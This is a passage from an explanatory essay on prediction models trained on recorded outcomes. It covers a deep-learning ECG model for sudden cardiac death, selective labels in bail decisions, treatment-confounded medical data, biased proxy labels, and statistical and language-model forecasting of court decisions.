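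These comparisons measure the model against the profession's main measurement rather than cardiologists' own judgment. Most patients the model flags will be alive a year later, and most sudden deaths happen to people it does not flag. The *Peer Review File* published by *Nature* includes more detailed figures from an earlier draft. In that draft, the flagged group accounted for 20.4% of the sudden deaths, while patients with a low ejection fraction accounted for 18.1%.

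The draft also indicated that doctors had information the model lacked. The model's predicted risks matched the observed death rates well overall, but patients who had received an ultrasound died more often than predicted. Doctors tend to order the ultrasound when they are worried about a patient. Patients at high risk according to both the model and the ultrasound had by far the worst survival, so a cardiologist with both results would do better than one with either alone.

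#### Data that nobody could look at

If researchers keep adjusting a model and checking it against the same test data, the model can end up fitting those data well but doing badly on others. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained the model on 30% of the Swedish data, evaluated it on another 30% during development, and left the remaining 40% untouched in what they called a lockbox.

During peer review, they told the journal's editor that if the paper moved forward, they would retrain the model in exactly the same way on the 60% they had already used, freeze it, and then reproduce their main results on the lockbox. They said they would understand if a poor result changed the editor's mind.

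The AUC rose from 0.837 in the draft to 0.872 on the locked data. Training on twice as many patients may explain the improvement, but the score would probably have fallen if the earlier result had come from repeated adjustment. All the data came from one region, so testing on the locked data could not show whether the result depended on peculiarities of that region's patients and equipment.

#### Tests in the United States and Taiwan

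For external validation, the researchers applied the model to data from a health system in San Diego and a hospital in Taipei. Neither dataset recorded the same outcome as the Swedish death certificates.

| Data | Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, locked data | Sudden cardiac death on a death certificate | 0.872 |
| United States | A dangerous heart rhythm recorded within a year | 0.822 |
| Taiwan | A later cardiac arrest caused by a dangerous rhythm | 0.767 |

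In the American data, 29.1% of the riskiest 2.2% of electrocardiograms were followed by a dangerous heart rhythm within a year, compared with 3.8% of all electrocardiograms. These rhythms were ventricular tachycardia, in which the heart's main chambers beat too fast, and ventricular fibrillation, in which they only quiver. They can kill within minutes, but some stop by themselves.

One referee thought these tests were so different from the Swedish one that the researchers should move them to a supplement or drop them. The American outcome was not sudden death, and the Taiwanese patients had all come to an emergency department. The researchers agreed that the differences made the scores hard to interpret and added warnings to the paper, but they kept the tests. They replied that no measure of sudden cardiac death is perfect. Some cardiologists distrust death certificates and prefer detailed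 case reviews like those in Taiwan, while those who implant defibrillators care most about rhythms that a shock can stop. The reply is persuasive about ranking, since a model that had only learned how Swedish doctors fill in death certificates should not have predicted heart rhythms recorded in California.

The paper is less persuasive about calibration. Both referees asked for more than the AUC, and one pointed out that the draft had not assessed calibration. The researchers added curves that showed a good match between predicted and observed risk in Sweden. The match in Taiwan also looked good, but the team that built the Taiwanese dataset had chosen how many patients without an arrest to include, so its overall risk was artificial. In the American data, the model predicted sudden death but the records were of heart rhythms, so the two should not match. The observed rate rose steadily with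 the predicted risk, as the researchers expected, but this does not show that a predicted 7% risk of sudden death would mean 7% in California.

The draft had flagged the riskiest 1.8% of electrocardiograms in each country. Another referee asked how a hospital could use the model without knowing how risk was distributed among its own patients, so the researchers applied the Swedish cut-off, a predicted risk of 4.0%, in every country. In the American data, it flagged 22.6% of electrocardiograms, and 10.9% of those preceded a dangerous rhythm within a year. Few hospitals could investigate more than a fifth of their patients for defibrillators, so each would probably need to set its own cut-off.

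The model also predicted dangerous rhythms better in the United States than in Sweden, with AUCs of 0.792 and 0.743 in the draft. A referee was surprised and suspected a weakness in the model. The researchers offered two explanations. Risk varies more among American patients, which makes them easier to rank. American hospitals also receive higher payments when they record these rhythms, so they have more reason to look for them. If a Swedish patient has a dangerous rhythm that nobody records, a correct prediction counts as a mistake. The researchers could not confirm the second explanation, because the Swedish records contained almost nothing about heart monitoring outside hospital. Still, it illustrates a weakness of many outcome labels, which exist only when someone observes and records the outcome.

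#### Deaths the model should not predict

A network might appear to predict sudden cardiac death when it has only learned to recognise people who are old or generally ill. The researchers checked for this with what they called a placebo test. They measured how well the model distinguished patients whose hearts had stopped for reasons other than a dangerous rhythm from patients whose hearts had not stopped. The model should do badly at this if it had detected an electrical problem, but about as well as it did at predicting sudden cardiac death if it had detected general illness.

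In the draft, the model's AUC for these arrests was only 0.585, far below its AUC for arrests caused by a dangerous rhythm. The 95% confidence interval (0.545 to 0.662) excludes 0.5, the value expected by chance. The model had therefore probably picked up some general illness as well, but general illness cannot account for most of its accuracy.

#### Redrawing heartbeats until the sign became visible

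Other groups have trained networks for this purpose, including Oberdier, Neri and colleagues in *Sudden cardiac arrest prediction via deep learning electrocardiogram analysis*. A cardiologist, however, cannot learn what to look for from a prediction alone. Common tools can highlight the part of a tracing that most influenced a network, but they do not show what is wrong with that part. So Obermeyer and colleagues trained another network to draw heartbeats.

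This network learned to compress a heartbeat into a list of numbers, z, and to redraw a realistic heartbeat from the list. The researchers started with a real tracing from a low-risk patient and changed the numbers slightly, in whichever direction raised the predicted risk. If g(z) is the heartbeat drawn from z and f is the risk that the prediction model gives it, a step of this kind is

z_new = z + η∇f(g(z))

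where ∇f(g(z)) is the direction in which the risk rises fastest and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeating the step thousands of times produced something like a film, in which an ordinary heartbeat gradually became a dangerous one. The drawing network was necessary because changes made directly to the tracing could have raised the predicted risk by producing shapes that no heart makes.

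Cardiologists already knew many of the changes, such as a leftward tilt in the direction of the heart's electrical activity, but one was new. It appeared in aVL, one of the 12 leads, or electrical views of the heart, in a standard electrocardiogram. Normally, the tall spike in this lead drops sharply, dips below the baseline and comes back up. In the high-risk version, the line slopes down more slowly and never goes below the baseline. Cardiologists had studied electrocardiograms for more than a century, but nobody had described this slurred shape as a warning sign.

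A referee found it "striking and almost startling" that a single lead should matter so much, and asked whether repeating the process would give the same result. The researchers replied that aVL had shown the clearest change in each of several runs. But when they measured the slurring in the other leads, it predicted sudden death about as well in most of them. They also trained 12 new models, each on a single lead, which had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82. The aVL model scored 0.79, and the model that used all 12 leads scored 0.84. The sign is easiest to see in aVL, but the information is spread across the whole electrocardiogram. The researchers think this points to a problem throughout the heart muscle rather than in one spot.

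The other referee wondered whether the slurring was just a by-product of the leftward tilt, which cardiologists already knew about. When the researchers included both in the same statistical analysis, the slurring added information of its own, about as much as the tilt did.

A cardiologist who learned to spot the new sign would still gain only a small part of the model's ability. Simple measures of the slurring had AUCs of about 0.60 in the draft, and the researchers say they highlighted it because it suggests what might be wrong with the heart, not because it predicts well alone. The study gives good evidence that a model trained on outcomes can find a pattern nobody knew, but most of the model's advantage over the ejection fraction remains unexplained.

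#### Evidence the study still lacks

The proposed cause is scar tissue. Some of the high-risk patients also had MRI scans, which showed faint scarring spread through the heart muscle. Scars can break up the electrical signal as it travels, which would fit the slurred shape. Obermeyer calls the link preliminary because nobody has yet confirmed it by examining heart tissue samples.

It is also unclear whether the patients the model flags would benefit from a defibrillator. Some already had one, and they were 54.4% less likely to die than the researchers would have expected from their high risk and from having a device. But doctors had chosen who got a defibrillator, partly for reasons not recorded in the data. In the draft, lower-risk patients with a defibrillator had a higher rate of sudden death than those without one, probably because doctors had given the devices to people they were worried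 about, often with good reason. The researchers are somewhat reassured that the same method, applied to patients with a low ejection fraction, gave an estimated benefit close to the one found in randomised trials.

The researchers say that only randomised trials can settle the question for the patients their model flags. Every test so far has used past records, so prospective studies also have to show that the model works on new patients. Sumeet Chugh, who directs a cardiac arrest prevention centre at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and was not involved, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose who gets a defibrillator. Obermeyer would not recommend a defibrillator based on the model alone, and suggests using the model to decide who should have further tests.

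Independent researchers cannot yet run the model because the team has not released the weights, the numbers that training produces. When a referee complained about this, the researchers said they would prefer to release them but were unsure how European privacy law would apply, and hoped to reconsider after publication. In the meantime, others can check the slurred shape by calculating it from any standard electrocardiogram.

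## How records mislead a model

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model overestimated the heart-attack risk of untested patients because it had learned only from patients whom doctors chose to test. More records from the same hospital would have led to the same error. Training a model on outcomes keeps it from copying practitioners' opinions, but practitioners still decide whose outcomes become known, what treatment patients receive before the outcome, and what gets written down.

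### Outcomes that exist only where someone acted

Bail decisions illustrate the problem of selective labels. In New York City, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial, based largely on the risk that the defendant will not appear in court. Court records show whether released defendants appeared, but nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. For 500 of them, a relative comes to the hearing and promises to bring them back, and 10% of this group would miss court if released. Of the other 500, 40% would. If judges release the first group and detain the second, a model trained on the known outcomes will predict a 10% risk for anyone with this record, although the true average is 25%. A court that trusted the model and released everyone would have 250 missed appearances instead of the predicted 100.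 The error is in the opposite direction from the one in the heart-attack study because judges release people who seem safe, while doctors test people who seem ill.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues had to overcome this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) to find out whether an algorithm could choose better than New York's judges. They used the fact that, within a given courtroom and shift, cases reach judges more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others.

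Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 15 miss court. Researchers can have the algorithm pick 30 of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. Because all 90 were released, the researchers know which ones missed court. If only 9 of the remaining 60 did, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge, who released the same number.

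In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell in the simulations, including violent crime, and the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time. These results matter because judges may care about more than the outcome an algorithm predicts, and an algorithm that prevented missed appearances by releasing more violent people would be no improvement.

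Comparing lenient and strict judges provides no information about people whom even the most lenient judges detain, such as the 10 in the example. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out what researchers can still infer. Without further assumptions, they cannot show that a judge makes prediction mistakes, because any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate predictions. Every detained defendant might have fled, or the judge might have reasons unrelated to risk for treating some kinds of defendant more leniently.

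Two assumptions make a test possible. The first is that only certain characteristics, such as race and age, affect how willing a judge is to detain someone of a given risk. The second is a limit on how many detained defendants would have missed court, which a more lenient judge's records can supply. In the example, 18 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants missed court and 10 stayed in jail, so between 18 and 28 would have missed court if all had been free. The strict judge's defendants are similar, and 15 of those released missed court. Between 3 and 13 of the 40 detained would therefore have missed court if released, a rate of 7.5% to 32.5%.

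Now suppose that the strict judge also released defendants of the same race and age who had often missed court before, and that 40% of them missed it again. A judge who predicted risk accurately would release people below some level of risk and detain those above it, whatever extra information came up in the courtroom. The released group would then miss court less often than the detained group would have if released. But 40% is higher than the detained group's rate could be, so the judge must have misjudged the risks.

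*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, at least 5,000 each. At least 20% of them made systematic mistakes, mainly by treating high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. The true share may be higher, because the test only identifies judges whose decisions no private information could justify. New York changed its bail rules in 2019, so the results may not apply to its judges now.

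Rambachan's 2022 working paper supports a narrower use of algorithms than Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation might suggest. According to Rambachan, their comparison pooled the judges, which required assuming that they all had the same preferences and the same kind of private information. When Rambachan dropped these assumptions, letting an algorithm decide only the very high-risk and very low-risk cases that judges got wrong did at least as well as the judges. Letting it decide every case could do better or worse, depending on how society weighs missed court appearances against detention.

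The most direct remedy is to act on some randomly chosen cases, as tax authorities do when they audit returns at random. But a court could hardly release defendants at random, and a hospital could not justify performing heart procedures on randomly chosen people who seem healthy.

Sometimes whole patients are missing from the data, as well as outcomes. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, give the example of Epic's sepsis model, which Epic trained on data from three health systems and hospitals then used across the United States. Critics later found that it worked poorly elsewhere. The researchers derived a limit on how badly a model could do in the wider population:

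average error in the population ≤ average over recorded patients of (w × φ × error)

The weight w corrects for known differences between the records and the population. If people on low incomes make up 10% of a hospital's patients but 20% of the population, each error the model makes on them counts twice. The factor φ accounts for characteristics, such as disability, that affect who enters the records but that researchers can't fully observe in the population. It is set for the least favourable case.

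The limit holds only if researchers have identified everything that determines who enters the records, and if every kind of person has some chance of entering them. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, the second condition fails. A hospital can use the limit to decide against using a model, but the limit does not improve the model.

### Patients who did well because of their treatment

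Even when every patient's outcome is known, treatment may have changed the outcomes. In a well-known example from the mid-1990s, a project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one program learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate to below the average.

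Suppose that 95% of asthmatic patients receive intensive care and 4% of them die, while 20% of those treated at home die. The death rate in the records is

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%

If 11% of other pneumonia patients die, a model will correctly predict that asthmatic patients, with a death rate of 4.8%, have less than half the risk. But that death rate depends on the 95% share. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it would change that share, and the death rate among asthmatic patients would rise towards 20%.

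An insurer forecasting next year's deaths under current practice should therefore use 4.8%, but the same number can be dangerous for a doctor deciding whether to admit someone. The doctor needs to compare 4% with 20%, and a model trained only to predict death doesn't separate the two. Testing the model on held-out data from the same hospital will not reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care.

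The 1990s researchers also trained neural networks, which were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it. They could have corrected the network for asthma as well, but not for similar patterns they did not know about.

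Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible model whose parts doctors could still inspect as graphs. They used records from 14,199 patients in the same project. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of harder-to-interpret methods such as random forests. It again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

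A doctor can delete or reverse such a pattern, but only after recognising it as false. If a model is supposed to know more than doctors do, its most valuable discoveries would surprise them too, and deleting every surprising pattern would remove those discoveries along with the errors. Deleting the asthma feature may not be enough, because a model with enough other information, such as a prescription for an inhaler, can infer who has asthma.

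Caruana later told NCMJ, a medical journal, that every model trained on medical data has learned several things that are true in the data but wrong for its intended use. That is an expert's impression rather than a measured rate, but nothing about newer models removes the problem. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues, 2026) argues that large health models find patterns across populations but may lack the evidence to choose a treatment for one person. That choice requires knowing what would have happened under the alternative treatment, which no patient's record contains.

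One proposal is for a large model to suggest treatments that patients then test in single-patient trials. A patient might, for example, switch between two painkillers each week and rate their pain each day. These trials suit chronic conditions and treatments that wear off quickly. They would not work for pneumonia, because a patient cannot try staying at home one week and intensive care the next. For decisions like that, hospitals need randomised trials across many patients, or natural experiments like the differences between shifts in the heart-attack study.

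### Costs and diagnoses in place of illness

A model can also learn to predict the wrong thing. Hospitals want to know who is ill, but illness is hard to measure, so they often use a proxy from their records, such as the cost of care. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in one group, and $1,500 on patients in another group who find it harder to get care. If a program offers extra help to everyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000, patients in the first group qualify with four conditions, but patients in the second need six, because five would bring their predicted costs to only $7,500.

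*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found racial bias in a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to identify patients with complex health needs for extra care. The algorithm predicted patients' costs, but Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

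The algorithm did what its developers had trained it to do. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that it was well calibrated, since Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs. But among patients at the 97th percentile of risk, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. A developer who checked only costs would have missed this difference.

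The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86%, while PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* gives 84%. But the number of recorded conditions is itself a proxy, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded diagnoses, however ill they are.

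In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how much illness is missing from diagnosis records. They studied 186,449 people in UK Biobank, which tested all participants' blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor saw a need for it. The researchers could therefore find people whose blood results were in the range for a disease but whose records contained no diagnosis or treatment.

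They then trained models to choose which tenth of the people without a diagnosis to test. Some models learned from recorded diagnoses and others from the blood results, but all used the same information about each person as input. The last column of the table compares the decision-tree models trained in these two ways.

| Condition indicated by the blood test | Not in the person's records | Of those, recorded within five years | Cases missed by training on records instead of blood results |
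|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% | 23% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% | 29% |

Among people whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range, 99% of those whose doctor had tested it in the previous year had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of the others. The people with recorded diagnoses were therefore not a random sample of those with the disease, and a model trained on such records partly learns who sees a doctor and gets tested.

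It is hard to predict which groups will have more unrecorded illness. Doctors recorded anaemia more often in the most deprived and non-white participants, and differences in severity did not explain this. The cost study might lead one to expect more unrecorded illness in these groups. For diabetes, the model trained on records found only 32% of the undiagnosed non-white participants with diabetic-range results, while the model trained on blood results found 89%. To do so, the second model selected 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, and only about 3% of those it selected had such a result.

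Bad labels can also make a model's test results misleading. Jeong and colleagues trained one model to predict who would be diagnosed with anaemia in the next five years. Of the decision-tree models they compared, it was the best at predicting later diagnoses but the worst at identifying people whose blood already showed anaemia. A hospital that judged the models against the diagnoses in its own records would have picked the one least able to find undetected cases.

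The remedy is to measure some people whether or not a doctor thinks they need it, and train and test models on those results. This costs money, and measurements can mislead too. The standard blood test for diabetes may give higher readings in South Asian and Black people with the same blood sugar. An abnormal result may also be temporary. When UK Biobank retested 452 people with undiagnosed anaemia a few years later, only 26% were still in the anaemic range. Doctors may have been right to leave some borderline results unrecorded, but this probably does not explain the models' poor performance. When Jeong and colleagues counted only more severe anaemia, the model trained on records missed 48% of the cases the other model found.

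### What practitioners know and records omit

Private information helps a practitioner only if it is relevant and the practitioner uses it well. In the bail example, a model that somehow knew the true average risk of 25% would be perfectly calibrated for the 1,000 defendants, but it could not tell them apart. If it had to release 500, about 125 would miss court. If a judge released the 500 whose relatives had come to the hearing, 50 would miss court. A judge who went by something irrelevant, such as the defendant's haircut, would do no better than the model.

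*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how well real judges use such information in a large mid-Atlantic US city where they can override an algorithm's recommendation. The algorithm adds up points for recorded facts such as earlier arrests and age at first arrest. Judges also see the defendant, a description of the alleged crime and notes from the officer who prepared the report.

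A lenient judge will have more missed court appearances and new arrests than a strict one, even if both predict equally well. To avoid confusing leniency with lack of skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80% it rated safest. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so the researchers estimated their behaviour from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. Without that step, they could have concluded only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

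In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding recommendations at random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed appearances and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The two groups used the recorded facts in much the same way, so the difference between them seems to lie in private information. The researchers trained another model to predict the judges' decisions from those facts alone, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. The weaker judges did worse than the model that imitated them, like most of Goldberg's clinicians. The stronger judges did better than the model that imitated them, so they must have added something useful that was not in the record.

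In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though one person's crime is almost no evidence about the next defendant.

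This is evidence against the idea that practitioners can generally make up for what a record omits, but it also shows that a simple algorithm had not captured everything worth knowing. A court could ask officers to record whatever the best judges notice and add it to the model. This would be easy for a defendant's financial resources but harder for a judge's impression of how the defendant answers questions.

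A court could instead let only the best judges override the algorithm. It would have trouble identifying them without a study like this one, because they were similar to the other judges in years of experience and political affiliation. The one notable difference was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

### Why more records leave these faults in place

Adding more cases reduces random error, but all four faults are systematic. When a model estimates a risk from n cases, the average squared error is

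bias² + σ²/n

where σ² measures how much individual outcomes vary and the bias is the gap between what the records show on average and the truth. Only the second part shrinks as n grows. In the bail example, 500 released defendants give an estimate of 10% with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Five million would reduce the standard error to about 0.01 points, but the estimate would still be 15 points below the true average. The larger archive makes the wrong answer look more certain.

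Chicago Booth reports that the cost algorithm's manufacturer checked the researchers' finding on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients and found the same bias.

Larger models have this problem too. Delphi-2M learned how diseases develop, but it also learned which of a participant's records UK Biobank had obtained. Jeong and colleagues cite a sepsis model that did much worse when researchers tested it only on data from before treatment began, so part of its accuracy had come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. In their own experiments, the model that best predicted later anaemia diagnoses was the worst at finding the disease. Those models were much smaller than Epic's Curiosity, but Curiosity learns from the same kind of diagnosis codes. As such a model grows, it should get better at predicting which codes doctors will enter, but it may not get better at finding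 disease.

Correcting one fault at a time may not be enough. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) found that methods for correcting proxy labels become unreliable when decisions also affect the outcomes, and developed a method that handles both problems together.

More records can help if they come from institutions with different practices. A hospital that sends every asthmatic patient with pneumonia to intensive care cannot learn from its own records how those patients would fare on an ordinary ward, but a database that includes hospitals with other policies might show this. But while New York defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random, patients are not assigned to hospitals that way. Hospitals that use intensive care less may also have healthier patients, and their low death rates would then make the ordinary ward look safer than it is.

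## Law: forecasting courts from their past decisions

A court's judgment gives a lawsuit a clear outcome that anyone can check a forecast against, but it doesn't show whether the court got the law right. A forecaster who predicted in 1896 that the US Supreme Court would uphold racially segregated railway carriages would have been correct. Lawyers now regard that ruling as a grave mistake, and the Court rejected segregation in public schools in 1954. A model trained on rulings learns to predict what courts will decide, which is a different skill from saying what the law requires.

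The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that by "the law" he meant prophecies of what courts will do. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) contrasts this with the view of the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who pointed out that people also use legal rules to guide their own conduct. Judges have to use them this way, because they can't decide a case by predicting their own decision.

Forecasts are still valuable to lawyers, who advise clients on whether to sue, settle or appeal. A lawyer may get little practice with a particular court over a career. Most lawyers who appear before the Supreme Court argue five to twenty cases there, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026). Paul Clement has argued 124, the most of any current advocate.

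### Supreme Court forecasts from a few facts

In a contest covering the term that began in October 2002, a statistical model and 83 legal experts forecast Supreme Court decisions before oral argument. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes the model, which used all 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. For each new case, it used six facts: which lower court had ruled, the area of law, the type of party bringing the appeal, the type of party opposing it, whether the lower ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the party bringing the appeal had challenged a law or practice as unconstitutional.

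The model turned these facts into a short series of questions for each justice. For Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, a liberal ruling by the lower court was enough to predict a vote to reverse it. Two cases that term concerned the use of race in university admissions, one at a law school and one for undergraduates. The cases were identical on all six facts, so the model predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. She voted to reverse only in the undergraduate case.

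*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger et al., 2004) reports that the model, though crude, correctly predicted 75.0% of case outcomes, compared with 59.1% for the experts. The experts were slightly better at predicting individual justices' votes, with 67.9% correct against the model's 66.7%, but they had particular trouble with O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. The experts' record on case outcomes improves if the forecast for each case is decided by a vote among its experts, which gives 40 correct forecasts, 21 wrong ones and 7 ties. The model's lead over these combined forecasts could be due to chance. The experts also did better on technical questions about courts' powers, while the model did especially well on economic cases.

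A determined scholar could read all 628 decisions, so the model's advantage did not depend on an archive too large for one person. Martin and colleagues suggest that the model benefited from giving every past case equal weight, whereas lawyers learn to concentrate on a few leading ones. Simple formulas had a similar advantage over clinicians.

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2017), used a far larger archive. The 2002 model worked only while the same nine justices sat together, so they built one that still worked when the membership changed and tested it on the years from 1816 to 2015. It correctly predicted 70.2% of 28,000 decisions and 71.9% of 240,000 votes (Digital Trends, *Machine learning algorithm can accurately predict Supreme Court outcomes*). Over the most recent century, it was only about 5% better than a simple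 baseline.

Always guessing "reverse" is a strong baseline at the Supreme Court because the justices choose their cases and tend to choose ones they think the lower court got wrong. In the 2024 term, that guess would have been right in 73% of cases. Stiglitz retrained the method of Katz and colleagues on some 80,000 votes going back to 1946, using only facts known by the time of oral argument, and it also got 73% right.

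### A language model against a crowd

Stiglitz's own model used a much smaller archive of about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes, starting in 2010. He left out older cases because they carry less information about the current Court and might dilute the newer ones. He trained an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters to predict each justice's vote from the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the transcript of the oral argument. The training data ended with the 2023 term, and he tested the model on the 2024 term. The model had already learned general language skills from other text, so its performance does not measure the value of court records alone.

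The comparison was with FantasySCOTUS, an online game whose organisers combine the players' forecasts.

| Forecaster | Term | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 2002 | 75% | 67% |
| Legal experts | 2002 | 59% | 68% |
| Method of Katz and colleagues, retrained | 2024 | 73% | 68% |
| Stiglitz's model | 2024 | 82% | 74% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 2024 | 76% | About 80% |
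| Always guessing "reverse" | 2024 | 73% | 65% |

The model predicted case outcomes better than the crowd but individual votes worse. This is possible because a forecaster can get a case right while getting some of the votes wrong. Suppose the Court reverses one case 9–0 and another 5–4. One forecaster predicts 5–4 reversals in both but swaps one justice from each side in the second. That forecaster gets both cases right but only 12 of 18 votes. Another predicts the unanimous case perfectly but misjudges one justice in the majority in the close case, and so predicts that the Court will affirm. That forecaster gets 17 of 18 votes right but only one case.

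The crowd also had more information. Players could read commentary and change their forecasts until shortly before the decision, while the model's forecast was final once oral argument ended.

The model's lead over the crowd on case outcomes is too small to show that it forecasts better. It got 46 of 56 cases right, and the crowd got 42 of 55, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog. In the 54 cases for which Stiglitz breaks down both sets of results, the difference is two cases. With 56 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from roughly 70% to 90%, which includes the crowd's score and the score for always guessing "reverse". The crowd's accuracy was 81%, 75% and 83% in the three previous terms (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, Back-to-Back Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS*), so it can change from one year to the next by more than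 the model's lead.

The best individual players forecast better than the crowd. The strongest player in the 2024 term scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points for votes. Players could revise their predictions late, but even so, this score suggests that at least one person predicted votes far better than the model.

The model erred mostly on cases in which the Court upheld the lower court. It identified only 7 of those 15 cases, and only one of the six that were unanimous. When the evidence was weak, it defaulted to predicting reversal, the Court's usual decision. Its probabilities were still fairly well calibrated, with an average error of about six percentage points for votes, so a lawyer could use them to tell a confident forecast from a doubtful one.

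Transcripts of oral argument improved the forecasts considerably, most for Justices Sotomayor and Jackson and hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. As with the survey that asked Dutch adults whether they intended to have children, direct information about the case at hand could help more than many additional past cases.

### Why accuracy scores flattered general language models

Lawyers can also ask a general language model for a forecast without training it on court records. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy on votes came from relying on the justices' usual ideological alignment rather than analyzing the particular case.

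A model can score well on winners and votes while misunderstanding the dispute. Suppose it treats a case as a political fight and predicts a 6–3 reversal, with the conservative justices in the majority. If the Court reverses unanimously on a narrow procedural point, the model still gets the winner and six of nine votes right. Stillwell and Harrington found that the models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court then resolved on technical grounds. A fairer test would measure how much a model improves on a forecast based only on each justice's usual voting pattern.

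All four models date from 2025, and general models have since improved. Josh Blackman, who helped build the 2017 model, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that AI agents now forecast the Court's decisions far better than his algorithm did. If so, the advantage of a specialised archive may be shrinking at the Supreme Court, whose cases attract much public commentary. General models have much less to draw on for an ordinary contract dispute in a state court.

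### How predictable ordinary lawsuits are

Studies of other courts have sometimes reported near-perfect accuracy because the text given to the model revealed the outcome. Two studies of France's highest court for civil cases reported accuracies of 97% and 98.6%. Zambrano (2025) explains in *The Judge Variable* that the court introduces a party's argument with one stock phrase when it will reject the appeal and another when it will allow it. A model trained on the text of the rulings could identify the outcome from these phrases without learning to forecast it.

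In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) forecast case outcomes using only what a litigant could have known at the time. They collected 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases in state and federal courts across 12 US states. At each filing, their model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. Its inputs excluded the document that recorded the outcome and anything else filed on or after that document's date. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%.

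The model compares a new case with old ones, as a lawyer would, but it can draw on tens of thousands of cases, while a lawyer might recall a handful. A program converts the text of each case so far into a list of 384 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. It then finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases that had already ended, and records how often plaintiffs won them. The model combines these win rates with other information, such as the area of law, the amount claimed, and the past results of the judge and law firms. The five most useful pieces of information were all win rates in similar cases.

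The forecasts were correct at 61% of filings, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement, the most common outcome in the test data. Each filing counts equally, so a lawsuit with 40 filings counts 40 times as much as one with a single filing. Harder cases last longer, so counting each lawsuit once would probably give a higher score.

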